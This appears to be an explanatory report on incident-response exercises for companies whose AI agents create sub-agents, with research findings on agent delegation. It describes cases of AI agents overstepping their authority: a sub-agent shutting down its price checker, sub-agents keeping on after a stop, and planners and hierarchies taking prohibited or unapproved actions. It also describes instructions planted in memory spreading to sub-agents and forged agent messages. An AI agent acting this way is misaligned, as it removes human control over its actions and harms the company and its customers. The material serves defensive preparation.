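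The team pays most attention to the noisy traffic, although the less noticeable change to the settings happened two days earlier. Kramarz argues that attacks by groups of agents are easy to notice now but will become harder to detect as people train or instruct agents to stay hidden. If so, facilitators should sometimes leave out the traffic alert and see whether the players have any routine, like the weekly review, that would reveal the change.

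### Questions with a clock

SANS, a security training organisation, has published nine questions for testing whether a team is ready for an attack by agents. SANS based them on a July 2026 break-in, in which the attacking agent issued about 20,000 commands, and on the discussion afterwards between the affected company and other security leaders. A facilitator can add the questions to an exercise scenario, as they don't come with one. SANS chose questions with concrete answers, many of which a team can time, because a team can too easily answer yes to "Do we have a tool for this?"

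The most useful exercise for a company with agents concerns service accounts, which are logins for software instead of people. The team picks one at random and times how long it takes to find out what the account has done in the last 90 days and what it can reach. The lookup changes nothing on a live system, so it can be part of a tabletop exercise. It also produces a measurement, unlike most of the discussion. If the lookup takes forty minutes, the Ferncliff team would receive three injects before learning what Harbor's credential could open.

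The facilitator could make the question harder by drawing only from accounts that agents use and asking how many agents have used each one. With the sales agent described earlier, the team might quickly list everything read through the account but not know which of the forty sub-agents had read each item.

Three other questions are about speed. If a slow attack began at 2 a.m. on a Saturday, would anyone get a call within the hour? How long would the team need to build a reliable timeline from more evidence than it usually reviews in a quarter? How long would it take to replace every credential, and when did the team last do so for real? In the July attack, alerts went off, but their severity was too low to reach anyone on call over the weekend.

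SANS also asks what limits an agent's privileges and whether the limit works. Players can name the limit from memory or from documents, but they need a test to find out whether it works. They also need a test to find out whether the company could prove that nobody had tampered with its files and models, rather than just find no evidence of tampering.

The July responders found that the AI tools they wanted to use for the investigation can refuse to process an attacker's code, so SANS also asks whether a team could switch to a model under its own control without waiting for a purchase order. Another question is whether the response plan covers a vendor's internal test breaking into the company's systems, including whom to call and what to tell customers.

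The last question is whether the team has rehearsed two or more serious incidents in the same week. With agents, the team may not know how many incidents there are. Copperleaf's players argue about this when the notes appear on the scratchpad. A company with forty sub-agents could open several investigations before noticing that all the tickets have the same cause.

SANS sells training and matches each question to its courses, so it benefits when a team does badly. The questions are still good, and a company can answer them without buying anything.

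### The missing sub-agent

The next table compares Synergetic's scripts on four points that matter when agents create agents. The last column shows the sales agent with forty sub-agents for contrast, which is an example and not a published script.

| | Ferncliff's support agent | Copperleaf's visitors | Sales agent with forty sub-agents |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Is there a sub-agent? | No | Unknown | Yes, forty |
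| Who can stop it? | Ferncliff, at some cost to its customers | Nobody at Copperleaf, which can only block traffic, accounts and features | IT can stop the parent, but has to find the others |
| Does authority outlive it? | Yes. Stopping Harbor leaves its credential valid, and the contractor's account still works | Yes. The trusted account and the changed setting remain when the visitors leave | Yes. The tokens stay valid after the agents stop |
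| Who approved it? | The company built Harbor, but nobody kept track of its credential | Nobody remembers approving the trusted account | The director asked for briefings, and nobody approved forty agents |

Both scripts prepare players well for handling access that outlasts its purpose. Neither requires players to trace which agent created which, or to check that a stop signal has reached every agent, so a company could do well in both exercises and still be unable to find an orphaned sub-agent.

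The closest thing to a public script on agents that create agents is in a tutorial for a developer's open-source software. *Incident Simulation & Tabletop Exercises* explains how to generate an exercise from a "replication" scenario, with decision points, injects, a facilitator guide and a scoring rubric. Users can also write their own scenarios. Elsewhere in the tutorial, "replication" means that an agent copies itself or spreads code without authorisation. In a company, creating the sub-agents may be entirely authorised, and the problem may be what they inherited or who is responsible for them.

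The project's simulator could help with that. *Simulator API* describes workers that create further workers according to a chosen pattern, with a default limit of three levels. In one pattern, each worker creates exactly one other. In another, the original worker creates as many workers as it can, and those workers create none, like the sales agent and its forty sub-agents. The program draws the resulting tree. A facilitator could give players such a tree with half the names missing and ask how they would find the rest, who could stop each worker, and which workers would keep running if the one at the top crashed.

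*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) is a public after-action report on rogue agents, but it is about governments rather than companies. It describes four runs of an exercise at RAND, a research organisation. Participants played senior officials advising the US president on national security after a worldwide cyberattack by AI agents. They favoured incompatible responses depending on whether they blamed China, terrorists or a rogue agent, so they wanted to identify the attacker quickly. Many also thought that if a rogue agent was responsible, it might have spread too far for any response to work.

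Companies can usually put off the question of who is responsible. Copperleaf's players have to discuss whether the answer matters in the next hour, and for most of their decisions it doesn't. They can disable the trusted account and restore the tool's settings whether a rival, a criminal or an unsupervised program made the change. The answer matters more later, when the company considers calling the police or has to tell clients what happened. The RAND participants' other main request, for a detailed response plan made before the crisis, applies to companies unchanged.

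No company appears to have published an after-action report on an exercise about sub-agents. Some may have held one without publishing a report, because few companies would want attackers or customers to read about weaknesses that might not be fixed yet.

### Who attends and how long it takes

*Test your scenario* (2026), from the Australian government's National AI Centre, is the smallest published format and needs three to five people and an hour. Its three scenarios cover a chatbot that misleads customers, a recruitment tool that may discriminate, and a grant application with false citations. None of them involves one agent passing work to another. Staff, executives and board members can all take part, and the facilitator does not have to be senior or an expert.

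The hour has ten minutes for the introduction, ten for a first discussion, thirty for the injects and ten for agreeing on actions. Preparation starts two weeks earlier, but players see the scenario only on the day. If someone says they would check the policy, the facilitator asks which policy, who owns it and where it is. The group ends with up to three priority problems and one to three actions it could realistically make progress on within a few months.

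This is an easy way to start, but an hour is too short for either of Synergetic's scripts. Ferncliff's seven injects would get about four minutes each, and the one about revoking credentials has several questions that need more time. At 15 minutes each, the seven injects would take 105 minutes, plus time for the introduction and the agreed actions. A team with only an hour could keep three: the decision to stop Harbor, the discovery of the export and the choice about revocation.

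The National AI Centre also tells facilitators to steer the discussion away from how the AI works and back to governance. That is sensible for the grant application, but with sub-agents, the governance problem depends on some technical facts. If nobody knows whether stopping a parent agent also stops its sub-agents, the players can't sensibly discuss who should be allowed to stop it. A workable compromise is to give an engineer a minute to answer. If the engineer doesn't know, the group records the gap and continues as if the sub-agents are still running.

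Cyber Storm, CISA's national exercise for critical infrastructure, is at the other extreme in size. HSToday's *CISA’s Cyber Storm X Marks Two Decades of National Cybersecurity Preparedness Exercises* put the expected attendance in autumn 2026 at 2,000, including lawyers, communications staff and IT managers. The exercise is where many of them first meet the people they would work with in a crisis. A company can get the same benefit with far fewer people if it invites those who would have to work together.

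Ferncliff's cast is a good starting point for that list because it includes both the agent's owner and someone who can accept the consequences of stopping it. But nobody in the cast owns the contractor's account, and there is no lawyer, although the scoring rubric includes a decision on whether to call one. For an agent that creates sub-agents, the company should also invite whoever can cancel the tokens and the owners of the systems that the sub-agents can change. Those owners may be the only people who can see what the sub-agents did.

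### Before or after the first approval

Published advice differs on when to hold the exercise. CyberRisk Alliance, which runs security publications and a membership group for security chiefs, has produced a 90-day plan for companies adopting agents. *CISOs Build Practical Playbook for Governing Agentic AI* (Damore, 2026) traces the plan to weekly meetings of more than 30 chief information security officers. Under the plan, set out in CyberRisk Alliance's *Agentic AI Executive Reporting Toolkit* (2026), companies spend the first 30 days listing their AI uses and choosing candidates for pilots, then begin controlled pilots in the next 30. The list for the final 30 days has six items. Approving the first production uses is second, and the tabletop exercise is fifth.

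OpenAI, by contrast, advises companies to hold response drills before they give an agent broad autonomy. A company could follow both recommendations, because CyberRisk Alliance may not have meant its six items as a strict sequence, an agent can go into production with very little autonomy, and a drill tests actions that a tabletop only discusses. But a company that works through the 90-day plan in order will put agents into production before its staff have discussed how to stop them.

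Companies have good reasons not to hold the exercise in the first month. Nobody knows yet which systems the agents will use, so the players would guess about permissions and probably argue about the technology. Pilots give the company real logs, real owners and some experience of how the agents go wrong. Senior people may also be more willing to spend a morning on the exercise when an agent is about to affect customers.

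Waiting until after approval to run the exercise creates a bigger problem. Ferncliff's first decision is difficult because customers already depend on Harbor, so stopping it would disrupt them. Stopping an agent during a small pilot disrupts little. If the players discover during the pilot that nobody can cancel the sub-agents' tokens, the company can withhold approval until somebody can. If they discover it after approval, the company must either withdraw a working service from its users or run it with a known gap.

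It is better to hold the tabletop exercise after the pilot and before the decision on production, three places earlier than in CyberRisk Alliance's list. If the pilot uses real customer data or can send messages outside the company, a one-hour discussion should also come before the pilot. A drill on the real controls can follow the exercise, before the agent gets more autonomy.

One exercise won't be enough if the agents keep changing. *Incident Simulation & Tabletop Exercises* recommends a new scenario every month, which is probably more than most companies will manage. OpenAI's advice to reassess agents when they gain new tools, data access or autonomy gives a more practical schedule. Permission to create sub-agents is one of those changes, so a company should hold another exercise before granting it, even if the agent has been in production for a year.

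## How authority goes wrong when agents delegate

Facilitators adding sub-agents to a published script need to know what can go wrong. Sub-agents can inherit too many permissions or the wrong information. An agent may carry out a request just because another agent sent it, or stop an agent it has no right to stop. Sub-agents can keep running after their parent has stopped, the records may not show who started the work, and the number of agents can grow far beyond what anyone intended. These failures can all happen without an attacker, though an attacker could exploit most of them.

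Reid and colleagues cover most of these problems in their chapter on systems in which one organisation governs every agent. They distinguish failures from risk factors, which are conditions that make failures more likely. The main risk factor is that agents can create other agents or give them work without a new check on authority at each step. A company can operate this way for years without trouble, so an exercise should include this condition in the background that players hear at the start and introduce the failures through injects.

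The other main analysis is *When Child Inherits* (Cai, Zhang and Hei, 2026), from the University of Louisiana at Lafayette. It sets out rules for systems that create agents and compares three open-source frameworks (software packages for building and running agents) against them. It assumes that an attacker already controls one agent and examines how far the harm could spread.

### What a sub-agent starts with

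Cai and colleagues describe the state of an agent *a* with five items, written s(a) = (ρ(a), κ(a), m(a), λ(a), ι(a)). The table's last column applies them to one of the forty sub-agents that write briefings for the sales director.

| Symbol | Meaning | Sub-agent writing one briefing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ρ(a) | Role | Briefing writer |
| κ(a) | Capabilities, such as creating, stopping or messaging other agents | May message its parent |
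| m(a) | Memory, meaning all the information it can use | One customer's name and contract terms |
| λ(a) | Lifespan, either one-time or persistent | One-time |
| ι(a) | Interaction mode, either a continuing conversation or a single task | Single task |

Tools and data are missing from the list because they depend on the role. In the model, τ(r) denotes the resources that role r may use, so the briefing writer should have only τ(briefing writer).

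When agent *a* creates agent *b*, the model adds *b* to the set of agents and the link (a, b) to the set of links, E. Every sub-agent has exactly one parent, so the system forms a tree with the main agent, a₀, at the top. This makes the rules easy to state, but in real systems an agent can get authority from more than one other agent. *VERA* (2026), a proposal for withdrawing delegated authority, gives the example of a task agent authorised by both a scheduling agent and a billing agent. A company that draws its agents as a tree could leave out one of those authorisations.

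### Full inheritance of permissions

Suppose the sales director gives her agent broad access because she uses it for many different tasks. The agent creates a sub-agent to correct the spelling in one briefing, and the harness gives the sub-agent all the parent's tools and tokens because nobody configured anything narrower. If the sub-agent then misreads its instructions, or follows a malicious instruction in the briefing, it could email every customer, and the mail service would accept the messages.

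Under Cai and colleagues' rule, Access(b) ⊆ τ(ρ(b)), a sub-agent can reach only the resources its role needs. The three frameworks they studied, OpenClaw, Hermes and Agent Zero, all broke this rule. By default, OpenClaw gave sub-agents every tool except those for managing sessions. With the researchers' settings, sub-agents could also use the command line, and in a demonstration one ran commands unrelated to its task. Hermes and Agent Zero did not tie resources to roles either, but they were harder to exploit because users had fewer ways to interact with their sub-agents and because Hermes asked for confirmation before some critical commands.

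The rule has a gap because it compares a sub-agent with its role but not with its parent. If a company defines a "database administrator" role, a parent that can only read the database could create an administrator without breaking the rule. Cai and colleagues propose a defence that closes this gap by preventing a parent from granting anything it doesn't hold. Scope attenuation needs to limit a sub-agent's access both to what its task requires and to what its parent has.

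Sub-agents commonly inherit their parent's full authority by default. In *EffGen* (2026), a framework for small language models, sub-agents inherit their parent's tools unless somebody changes the setting. In *Recursive Agent Harnesses* (2026), each sub-agent has the same tools as its parent and the same ability to create more agents.

Commercial tools combine inherited permissions with restrictions. According to Anthropic, the built-in sub-agents of Claude Code, its programming tool, inherit the parent conversation's permission rules, although most have fewer tools. Anthropic warns that if the parent runs in the mode that bypasses all permission checks, every sub-agent does too. An engineer who turns off permission prompts for one job therefore also turns them off for any sub-agents the parent creates later.

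Agents may also pass on a whole token because narrowing it takes an extra step. OAuth is a widely used standard for access tokens, and *Control the Chain, Secure the System* (Kolhe, 2026) notes that the holder of a traditional OAuth token can't narrow its permissions without going back to the server that issued it. Kolhe works for Okta, which sells identity software, but a company's own engineers can easily check the claim. In an exercise, they could identify the token that a new sub-agent would receive and list everything the token gives access to.

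### A request treated as proof of authority

Now suppose the sales agent can't issue refunds, but the finance department's billing agent can. While preparing a briefing, the sales agent finds a complaint about an overcharge and sends the billing agent a message: "Refund this customer £4,000." The billing agent treats the message as an approved instruction and issues the refund. The payment system accepts it because the billing agent is allowed to issue refunds, even though the request came from an agent that isn't.

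Computer scientists call this the confused deputy problem, and it is much older than language models. Reid and colleagues argue that agents are especially prone to it because developers generally don't train models to question the authority of whoever prompts them. *Trust propagation and structural containment in Multi-agent LLM pipelines* (2026) describes a case in which an attacker controls an agent with few permissions and uses it to forge a message that a more powerful agent accepts.

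As with the unauthorised subscription renewal, every individual check can succeed. Checking again at the time of payment would help only if the check covered the original request, because rechecking the billing agent's own permissions would produce the same result.

Spawning adds another route, because an agent that lacks a permission may be able to configure and start a new agent that has it. If the sales agent can choose any role for its sub-agents, it can create its own billing agent instead of persuading the existing one. The refund then comes from an agent with the correct role, so an investigator has to look at how that agent was created to find the problem.

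Companies can't solve this by having agents refuse all requests from other agents, because the system exists to pass on work. During an exercise, it is useful to ask the billing agent's owner what evidence of approval the agent needs besides the message, and who could forge that evidence.

### Information in the wrong agent's memory

Cai and colleagues distinguish three ways for a sub-agent *b* to receive memory from its parent *a*.

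| Mode | Rule | What the sub-agent may know |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Inherit-full | m(b) ⊆ m(a) | Anything its parent knows |
| Inherit-partial | m(b) ⊆ σ(a, b) | Only what its parent selects for it, written σ(a, b) |
| Agent-agnostic | m(b) ⊆ ∅ | Nothing from its parent |

A framework breaks the rule when a sub-agent receives more than its mode allows. The rule does not specify which mode a task needs, so a company could label every sub-agent "inherit-full", copy everything and still comply. Players should therefore discuss the choice of mode as well as whether the software respects it.

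A sub-agent can leak private information that it inherits from the agent that created it. For example, a director tells her agent in private that a customer is close to bankruptcy. An hour later, the agent creates a sub-agent to write to that customer about renewal, and the framework copies the whole conversation into the sub-agent's memory. In its message, the sub-agent mentions the customer's finances to explain the short payment deadline.

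OpenClaw copied the main agent's full context to each sub-agent it created. In one demonstration, the researchers told the main agent to read out a certain file whenever a user typed a particular word, then had it create a sub-agent to tell jokes about history. The sub-agent followed the rule too, although nobody had told it about the rule or the file. If every new agent gets a full copy, a malicious instruction in the main agent's memory reaches all its descendants.

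Hermes and Agent Zero passed on less because their sub-agents start from instructions written for a particular role. Cai and colleagues call this narrow by convention, since neither framework enforces a limit and the sub-agent receives whatever the parent includes.

Telling an agent to keep a secret is weaker protection than not giving it the secret. Reid and colleagues cite tests published by Mireshghallah and colleagues, in which models summarising meetings for several people leaked private information about 40% of the time despite explicit instructions not to. Those tests used models from 2024 or earlier, so the figure is weak evidence about current ones. Reid and colleagues attribute the leaks to developers training most models to talk with a single user, and that explanation may still apply. They also cite work from April 2026 that found models get worse at withholding information as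 conversations get longer.

A copied memory can also go out of date. Suppose the agent creates the forty sub-agents at 10.01, and at 10.02 the director tells it to leave out one customer because of a legal dispute. The parent has the correction, but the sub-agent writing to that customer has only the memory it received at 10.01. Cai and colleagues found no mechanism in any of the three frameworks for sending such corrections to sub-agents already at work. For the same reason, a security team that removed a malicious instruction from the parent would be wrong to assume it had also removed it from the sub-agents.

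*The Delegation Danger Band* (Hu and Ramachandran, 2026) measured how much outdated information affects small models. Each model received enough evidence to solve a task, the parent agent's correct conclusion, and up to 32 copies of an earlier conclusion that the parent had replaced. With 32 copies, a model with 1.7 billion parameters scored 19 percentage points lower than it did with the evidence alone. Models with 4 to 14 billion parameters scored higher than they did with the evidence alone, because they used the correct conclusion.

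The researchers then removed the correct conclusion and left only the evidence and the outdated conclusion. The four models tested this way followed the outdated conclusion 69% to 97% of the time. This version is closer to the director's case, in which the sub-agent never receives the correction. Larger commercial models may weigh evidence better, but that wouldn't help the sub-agent writing to the customer, because it has no evidence of a legal dispute.

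A company could start every sub-agent with a clean memory, but this makes incidents harder to investigate. Anthropic documents that Claude Code's sub-agents start fresh unless the user or agent copies the current conversation to them, and that only a sub-agent's final message returns to the parent. A team that reads the parent's conversation after an incident will therefore not find the files the sub-agent opened.

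### Agents stopped by the wrong agent

A sub-agent can shut down the agent that checks its work. Suppose the sales agent has created one sub-agent to write discount offers and another to check their prices. The checker keeps rejecting offers. The writer has an instruction in its memory to remove anything that delays the work, so it shuts down the checker, and the offers go out unchecked.

Cai and colleagues' rule lets an agent stop another only if it has the capability to stop agents and is either the other's direct parent or the main agent. OpenClaw broke this rule. The researchers had a main agent create two sub-agents, one to report the price of Bitcoin every half hour and one to update it every ten seconds. When they told the first sub-agent to stop the second, it did, although neither had authority over the other. Hermes and Agent Zero had no sub-agents with continuing conversations,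 so they could not fail in this way.

An owner would probably notice that the Bitcoin updates had stopped, but may not notice that a checker has stopped if its only output is an occasional objection. An exercise could test this with an inject that reports only that an hour has passed without objections.

Under the rule, if the main agent creates a sub-agent and that sub-agent creates another, only the main agent and the middle agent have the authority to stop the last one. If the middle agent crashes and IT then stops the main agent, no agent with that authority is still running, so a person has to find the last one.

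### Sub-agents that nobody stops

An orphaned sub-agent can do harm just by continuing to follow its last instructions. For example, IT stops the sales agent at 11.05, but one of that agent's sub-agents still emails a customer at 11.20.

A framework could obey all three of Cai and colleagues' rules and still leave orphans, because none requires a sub-agent to stop when its parent does. Reid and colleagues treat orphans as a sign that a company doesn't manage its agents' identities and lifespans properly. With proper records, somebody could at least find the running agents whose parents no longer exist.

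The available stop controls don't always help. *Airlock* (2026) compares the controls in several agent systems. A2A, a protocol for communication between agents, has no command to cancel everything, so an operator has to list the tasks and cancel them one by one. Each cancellation may still fail, because the protocol guarantees only an attempt. CrewAI, a framework for teams of agents, has no stop or cancel command, only limits on time and the number of steps.

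Even a successful stop may come too late for work in progress. In *Stop Means Stop*, Khan (2026) tested six agent frameworks and found that actions could still take effect after the software had reported a cancellation or timeout. An email could still go out after the sales director sees "cancelled" on her screen.

Work is even harder to trace once it has left the agent. *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) describes a remote worker that serves two principals. The sales agent might use such a worker when it asks the legal department's contract agent to send a customer a notice. The request goes into a queue. IT then cancels the task, revokes the sales agent's token and sees its process end. All three steps succeed, but the notice still goes out because the queue had already accepted the request.

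IT could keep the cancelled request from going through by stopping the contract agent, but the finance department is using that agent too. Zhu and Wang therefore reject both stopping everything below the sales agent, which would interrupt valid work, and leaving the contract agent alone, which would let the request go through. The company has to separate the work that depends on the sales director's authority from the work that doesn't.

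The paper also defines three answers to whether the authority is gone: yes, no and indeterminate. Missing evidence counts as indeterminate, and a timeout never changes that to yes. This is a good rule for players, who will often have only a confirmation message and an impression that activity has stopped.

### How much the framework tests prove

| Rule | OpenClaw | Hermes | Agent Zero |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
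| Stop only agents you have authority over | Broke it | No route to break it | No route to break it |
| Receive only permitted memory | Broke it | Kept it in part | Kept it in part |
| Use only the resources your role needs | Broke it | Broke it | Broke it |

Cai and colleagues repeated their OpenClaw demonstrations with models from five other vendors, and the failures appeared with all five, so a company can't fix them by switching models. Cai and colleagues also attribute the better results of Hermes and Agent Zero mostly to missing features rather than deliberate security design. A later version of either that added sub-agents with continuing conversations could also have the stopping problem.

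The evidence is strongest for OpenClaw, where the researchers ran working demonstrations of every failure. They kept most default settings but turned on command-line access. They told the affected developers before publishing, so newer versions may behave differently. Their model does not cover agents that run at the same time and interfere with one another, or systems that base access on something other than roles.

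One successful demonstration shows that a failure is possible, but not how often it happens in companies. Khan says that the small test programs establish "existence and mechanism" and that frequency is a separate question. Khan also measured how often real models produced one of the dangerous patterns, but on tasks written for the purpose, so the frequency in production remains unmeasured.

Incident reports can't yet show how often delegation goes wrong. Reid and colleagues note that the public databases mostly contain dramatic failures that had already become public, while companies keep quiet about the subtler ones they find internally. Calculating a rate also requires the number of delegations that went well, which a company can't count if it doesn't log its sub-agents.

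Facilitators should therefore be wary of any claim that one of these failures is the most likely. They can instead choose which failure to rehearse by how serious its consequences would be, once an engineer has confirmed that the company's settings allow it. If sub-agents can't create further agents, for example, there is little reason to spend an hour on agents multiplying out of control.

### Records that lose the person who asked

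Records can fail to show whose request started a task, even if every system keeps a log. For example, a sales director asks her agent for briefings. Her agent creates a sub-agent, which calls the contract agent, which deletes a contract it has classified as a duplicate. The contract database records a deletion by "contract-agent" but doesn't link it to the sales director's request.

*Auditable Agents* (2026) describes the same break, in which the log records the second agent's call but not that the first agent started the task. Summaries make this problem worse. *SARC* (2026), a proposal for governing agents, warns that if a record shows only that "the agent decided" something, readers can no longer tell whether the decision was delegated or the agent reached it by itself.

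*Observability for Delegated Execution in Agentic AI Systems* (Mishra and Sharad, 2026) proves that an investigator can't, in general, reconstruct the chain of delegation from timestamps. Suppose the sales director and the finance director both give tasks to the same agent at ten o'clock. The logs show six reads of customer records and one email, all by that agent. If nothing in the logs identifies the task behind each action, the email could equally well belong to either task, and more entries of the same kind won't settle which.

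The paper's example doesn't quite work, because its two supposedly different explanations sort the six logged actions in the same way, but the proof doesn't depend on the example. An investigator may still make a good guess if only one director had any reason to email that customer, but the team should record it as a guess.

Ordinary tracing, which links each request to the requests it causes, helps only partly. One person's task can produce several traces when agents retry or work in parallel, and one trace can contain work for several people. Mishra and Sharad of Splunk, which sells log-analysis software, propose a gateway that attaches the delegation to each action as it happens.

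Identifying the person responsible for a failure does not necessarily identify its cause. Reid and colleagues describe three reasons the cause may not be found: the records are incomplete, the records are complete but nobody can identify the decisive step, or no step was decisive. In an example of the third, one agent selects customers with late payments, a second offers them a discount for paying early, and a third sends the offers to the press list because the director asked for wide distribution. Each agent follows a reasonable instruction. Better logs solve the first problem and help with the second, but for the third, players may have to assign responsibility to whoever owns the whole system.

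Many companies may be unable to tell which person is behind an agent's actions. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) cites a survey by the Cloud Security Alliance and Strata in which 28% of organisations could trace agents' actions to a human sponsor in all their environments. This is a strict test, since a company with one poorly logged system would have to answer no.

Researchers disagree somewhat about how hard this is to fix. Reid and colleagues consider the technology for linking agents to owners mature. *AI Identity* (2026), a review of standards, finds that no protocol can prove which person authorised a particular action three or four steps down a chain. Both can be right, because a company can give each of its agents an identifier and record who started it, which is enough for most internal investigations. It is much harder to produce proof that another organisation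 could check without trusting the company's records.

### Runaway multiplication

Agents can multiply even when each one follows its instructions. An agent with a large task may create a sub-agent and hand over the whole task with the same instructions, and the sub-agent may then do the same. *LCM* (2026), which proposes a way of managing agents' memory, describes how this can produce an endless chain of agents that never do any work. If each agent creates several others, the chain becomes a tree. For example, if an agent asked for forty briefings creates forty sub-agents, and each of those creates forty more, the request starts more than sixteen hundred agents.

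If each agent creates *b* sub-agents and this continues for *d* generations, the total number of agents is

1 + b + b² + ... + b^d

If one agent creates four others (b = 4), and each new agent does the same until there are three generations after the first agent (d = 3), the generations contain 1, 4, 16 and 64 agents, or 85 in total. About three quarters of them are in the last generation, furthest from the person who made the request.

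| Sub-agents per agent | One generation | Two generations | Three generations |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4 | 5 | 21 | 85 |
| 5 | 6 | 31 | 156 |
| 40 | 41 | 1,641 | 65,641 |

The formula gives the total when every agent creates its full number of sub-agents. Most real trees would be smaller, because many tasks don't need dividing again.

Developers often limit the depth of delegation to three, but they count it differently. *AgentSpawn* (2026) proposes three levels and counts the original agent as the first, which allows two generations of sub-agents. *EffGen* sets a default maximum nesting depth of three, which allows three generations if its developers don't count the original agent. With four sub-agents per agent, two generations bring the total to 21 agents and three bring it to 85, so players who are told "the limit is three" should ask whether that includes the original agent.

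*EffGen* also allows at most five sub-agents at once by default. If that limit applies to each parent, up to 156 agents could run together; if it applies to the whole system, the number is far smaller. Either way, the limit doesn't cap the total, because new sub-agents can start when others finish. Failed sub-agents also get up to two retries. If four sub-agents each fail twice after creating sub-agents of their own, the parent has effectively created twelve sub-agents.

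Instead of a depth limit, *LCM* requires a sub-agent that delegates further to state which part of the work it is handing over and which part it will keep. It reports no runaway delegation in its tests.

The danger depends more on how many agents can act on real systems than on how many agents there are, though the total affects the cost and how hard the logs are to read. Wang (2026), in *Spawn Freely, Act Sparingly*, separates the two with R_A = m × s, where m is the average number of sub-agents that an agent with authority creates and s is the share of those sub-agents that also receive authority. If an agent creates four sub-agents on average and one in five receives authority, R_A is 0.8.

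Authority tends to die out after a few generations if each agent that holds it passes it to fewer than one new agent on average, however many harmless agents the system creates. If the average is above one, authority can keep spreading for as long as the system allows. If there is also no depth limit, making each agent more reliable can't bring the total risk close to zero, because there are always more agents that could fail.

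Depth limits remove that extreme case, but how often sub-agents inherit authority still makes a large difference. Suppose each agent with authority has a one in a thousand chance of causing serious harm, independently of the others. If all 85 agents have authority, the chance that at least one causes harm is about 8%. If agents with authority pass it to only one in five of their sub-agents, about three agents have it on average, and the chance falls to about 0.3%.

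The one-in-a-thousand figure is invented, and Wang says that the paper's simulations don't estimate the safety of agents in use. Assuming that agents fail independently is also generous, since 85 agents with the same model and similar instructions may all make the same mistake. Wang's analysis does account for defects that every agent shares, which set a minimum level of risk however few agents have authority.

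Players can work out the same figures for their own system if they know how many sub-agents an agent may create, how many generations the settings allow, and what share of the new agents can send, pay or delete. If nobody in the room knows that share, it is safest to assume that every sub-agent has its parent's access.

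## Experiments on delegating agents and human approvers

A company that lets agents delegate usually relies on the agents to pass on its limits when they assign work, and on a person to refuse requests that go too far. Both safeguards often failed in experiments published in 2026. Agents that respected a limit when working alone exceeded it far more often in a hierarchy, and people approved many requests they should have refused.

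### A planner and two specialists

In *Multi-Agent AI Safety as an Institutional Design Problem*, Abdullah X (2026) had language models act as a planning agent choosing a specialist to work on a confidential file. A specialist inside the company could do the job. One at another company would do it better, but the file was not allowed to leave the company without approval. The models faced this choice in invented legal, financial, research, procurement, personnel and operations tasks.

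The planner could take at most six actions, such as delegating the task, asking for approval or refusing. Using the outside specialist earned 10 points, or 9 with approval. Using the inside specialist earned 10, 8, 5 or 2 points depending on the scenario, and the lower scores made keeping the file inside less attractive. The software kept the file's original permission and a local version that parts of the workflow used. The two normally matched, but in a quarter of the scenarios the local version could change to allow a transfer that the original still prohibited.

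The main experiment ran 2,304 episodes with four models: Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, Mistral Small 4, GPT-4.1 Mini and DeepSeek V3.2. It compared six arrangements, with 384 episodes each. A guard is a program that checks every action and blocks prohibited ones.

| Arrangement | Episodes with a prohibited transfer | Tasks completed within the rules |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No rule | 46 (12.0%) | 86.5% |
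| Short written rule | 27 (7.0%) | 90.9% |
| Detailed written rule | 0 | 95.1% |
| Detailed written rule plus the original permission | 7 (1.8%) | 93.5% |
| Guard that checks the local permission | 22 (5.7%) | 93.2% |
| Guard that checks the original permission | 0 | 95.6% |

Without a rule, the violation rate was zero when the inside specialist paid as well as the outside one, and rose to 20.8% when the inside specialist paid least.

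Two arrangements reduced violations to zero. Under the detailed written rule, the planner never attempted a prohibited transfer. Under the guard that checked the original permission, it made attempts in 51 episodes. The guard blocked them all, and in 44 of those episodes the planner then finished the task by a permitted route. A company that changes models often has more reason to trust the guard, because a written rule works only if the new model follows it. Zero violations in 384 episodes is also compatible with a true rate of nearly 1%, which would mean many violations a day at a company whose agents make thousands of such choices daily.

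All 22 violations under the other guard happened in scenarios where the two permissions could differ. DeepSeek V3.2 accounted for 18 and Mistral Small 4 for the other four. The guard worked as designed, but it relied on a record that could be wrong. Facilitators can ask which record each permission check reads, and who or what can change it.

Abdullah X also ran the hardest cases with three more models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5. The violation rate was 40.3% without a rule and 13.9% with the guard that checked the local permission. There were again no violations with the detailed rule or the better guard.

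The experiment covers only the first decision in a chain. Once the planner had delegated to a capable specialist, the software marked the task complete and the specialist never acted, so the experiment didn't test whether a sub-agent would have respected the rule. The written rules and the guards also gave the planner different information, so the table isn't enough to establish whether instructions generally work better than guards. But the paper's 5,280 episodes across five studies cost about three dollars in model fees, so a company could easily afford to repeat the test with its own rules and models.

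Another study suggests that companies should be careful about how they tell agents their limits. Four agents shared 100 units of computing capacity, with a cap of 30 each. Among agents that needed less than 30 and were told to maximise everyone's welfare, 2 of 256 asked for exactly 30 when the cap was hidden, compared with 16 of 256 when they could see it. Telling them to request only what they needed reduced this to zero. A visible limit of five sub-agents might similarly lead some agents to create five when they need fewer, although the study didn't test that.

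### Limits lost at the first handoff

Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied how agents further down a delegation chain behave in *MasDrift*. They wrote 600 office tasks in which the user wants some work done but reserves certain actions for later approval. For example, an agent has to draft a medical referral letter and has a tool for faxing it, but faxing requires approval. The tasks contain no attacker or malicious instructions.

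The researchers gave the same tasks to single agents, to groups of equal agents, and to hierarchies in which supervisors divide the work and only the agents at the bottom use tools. The table shows averages for five models.

| Structure | Tasks completed | Tasks with an unauthorised action |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Single agent | 85.1% | 0.4% |
| Groups of equal agents | 86.1% | 0.7% |
| Hierarchy, one level of supervisors | 93.9% | 2.7% |
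| Hierarchy, two levels | 98.1% | 11.7% |
| Hierarchy, three levels | 98.6% | 19.8% |

The hierarchies got more work done, which is why companies would want them. But adding a third level of supervisors raised the completion rate by less than half a percentage point and the rate of unauthorised actions by eight points. The number of agents doesn't explain this increase, because the rate stayed below 1% in groups of eight equal agents. Xu and colleagues attribute it to supervisors restating the task in their own words, which may preserve the goal but leave out limits the user set. More than 70% of the lost limits disappeared at the first handoff. Deeper hierarchies also involved more handoffs and more tool use, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of depth.

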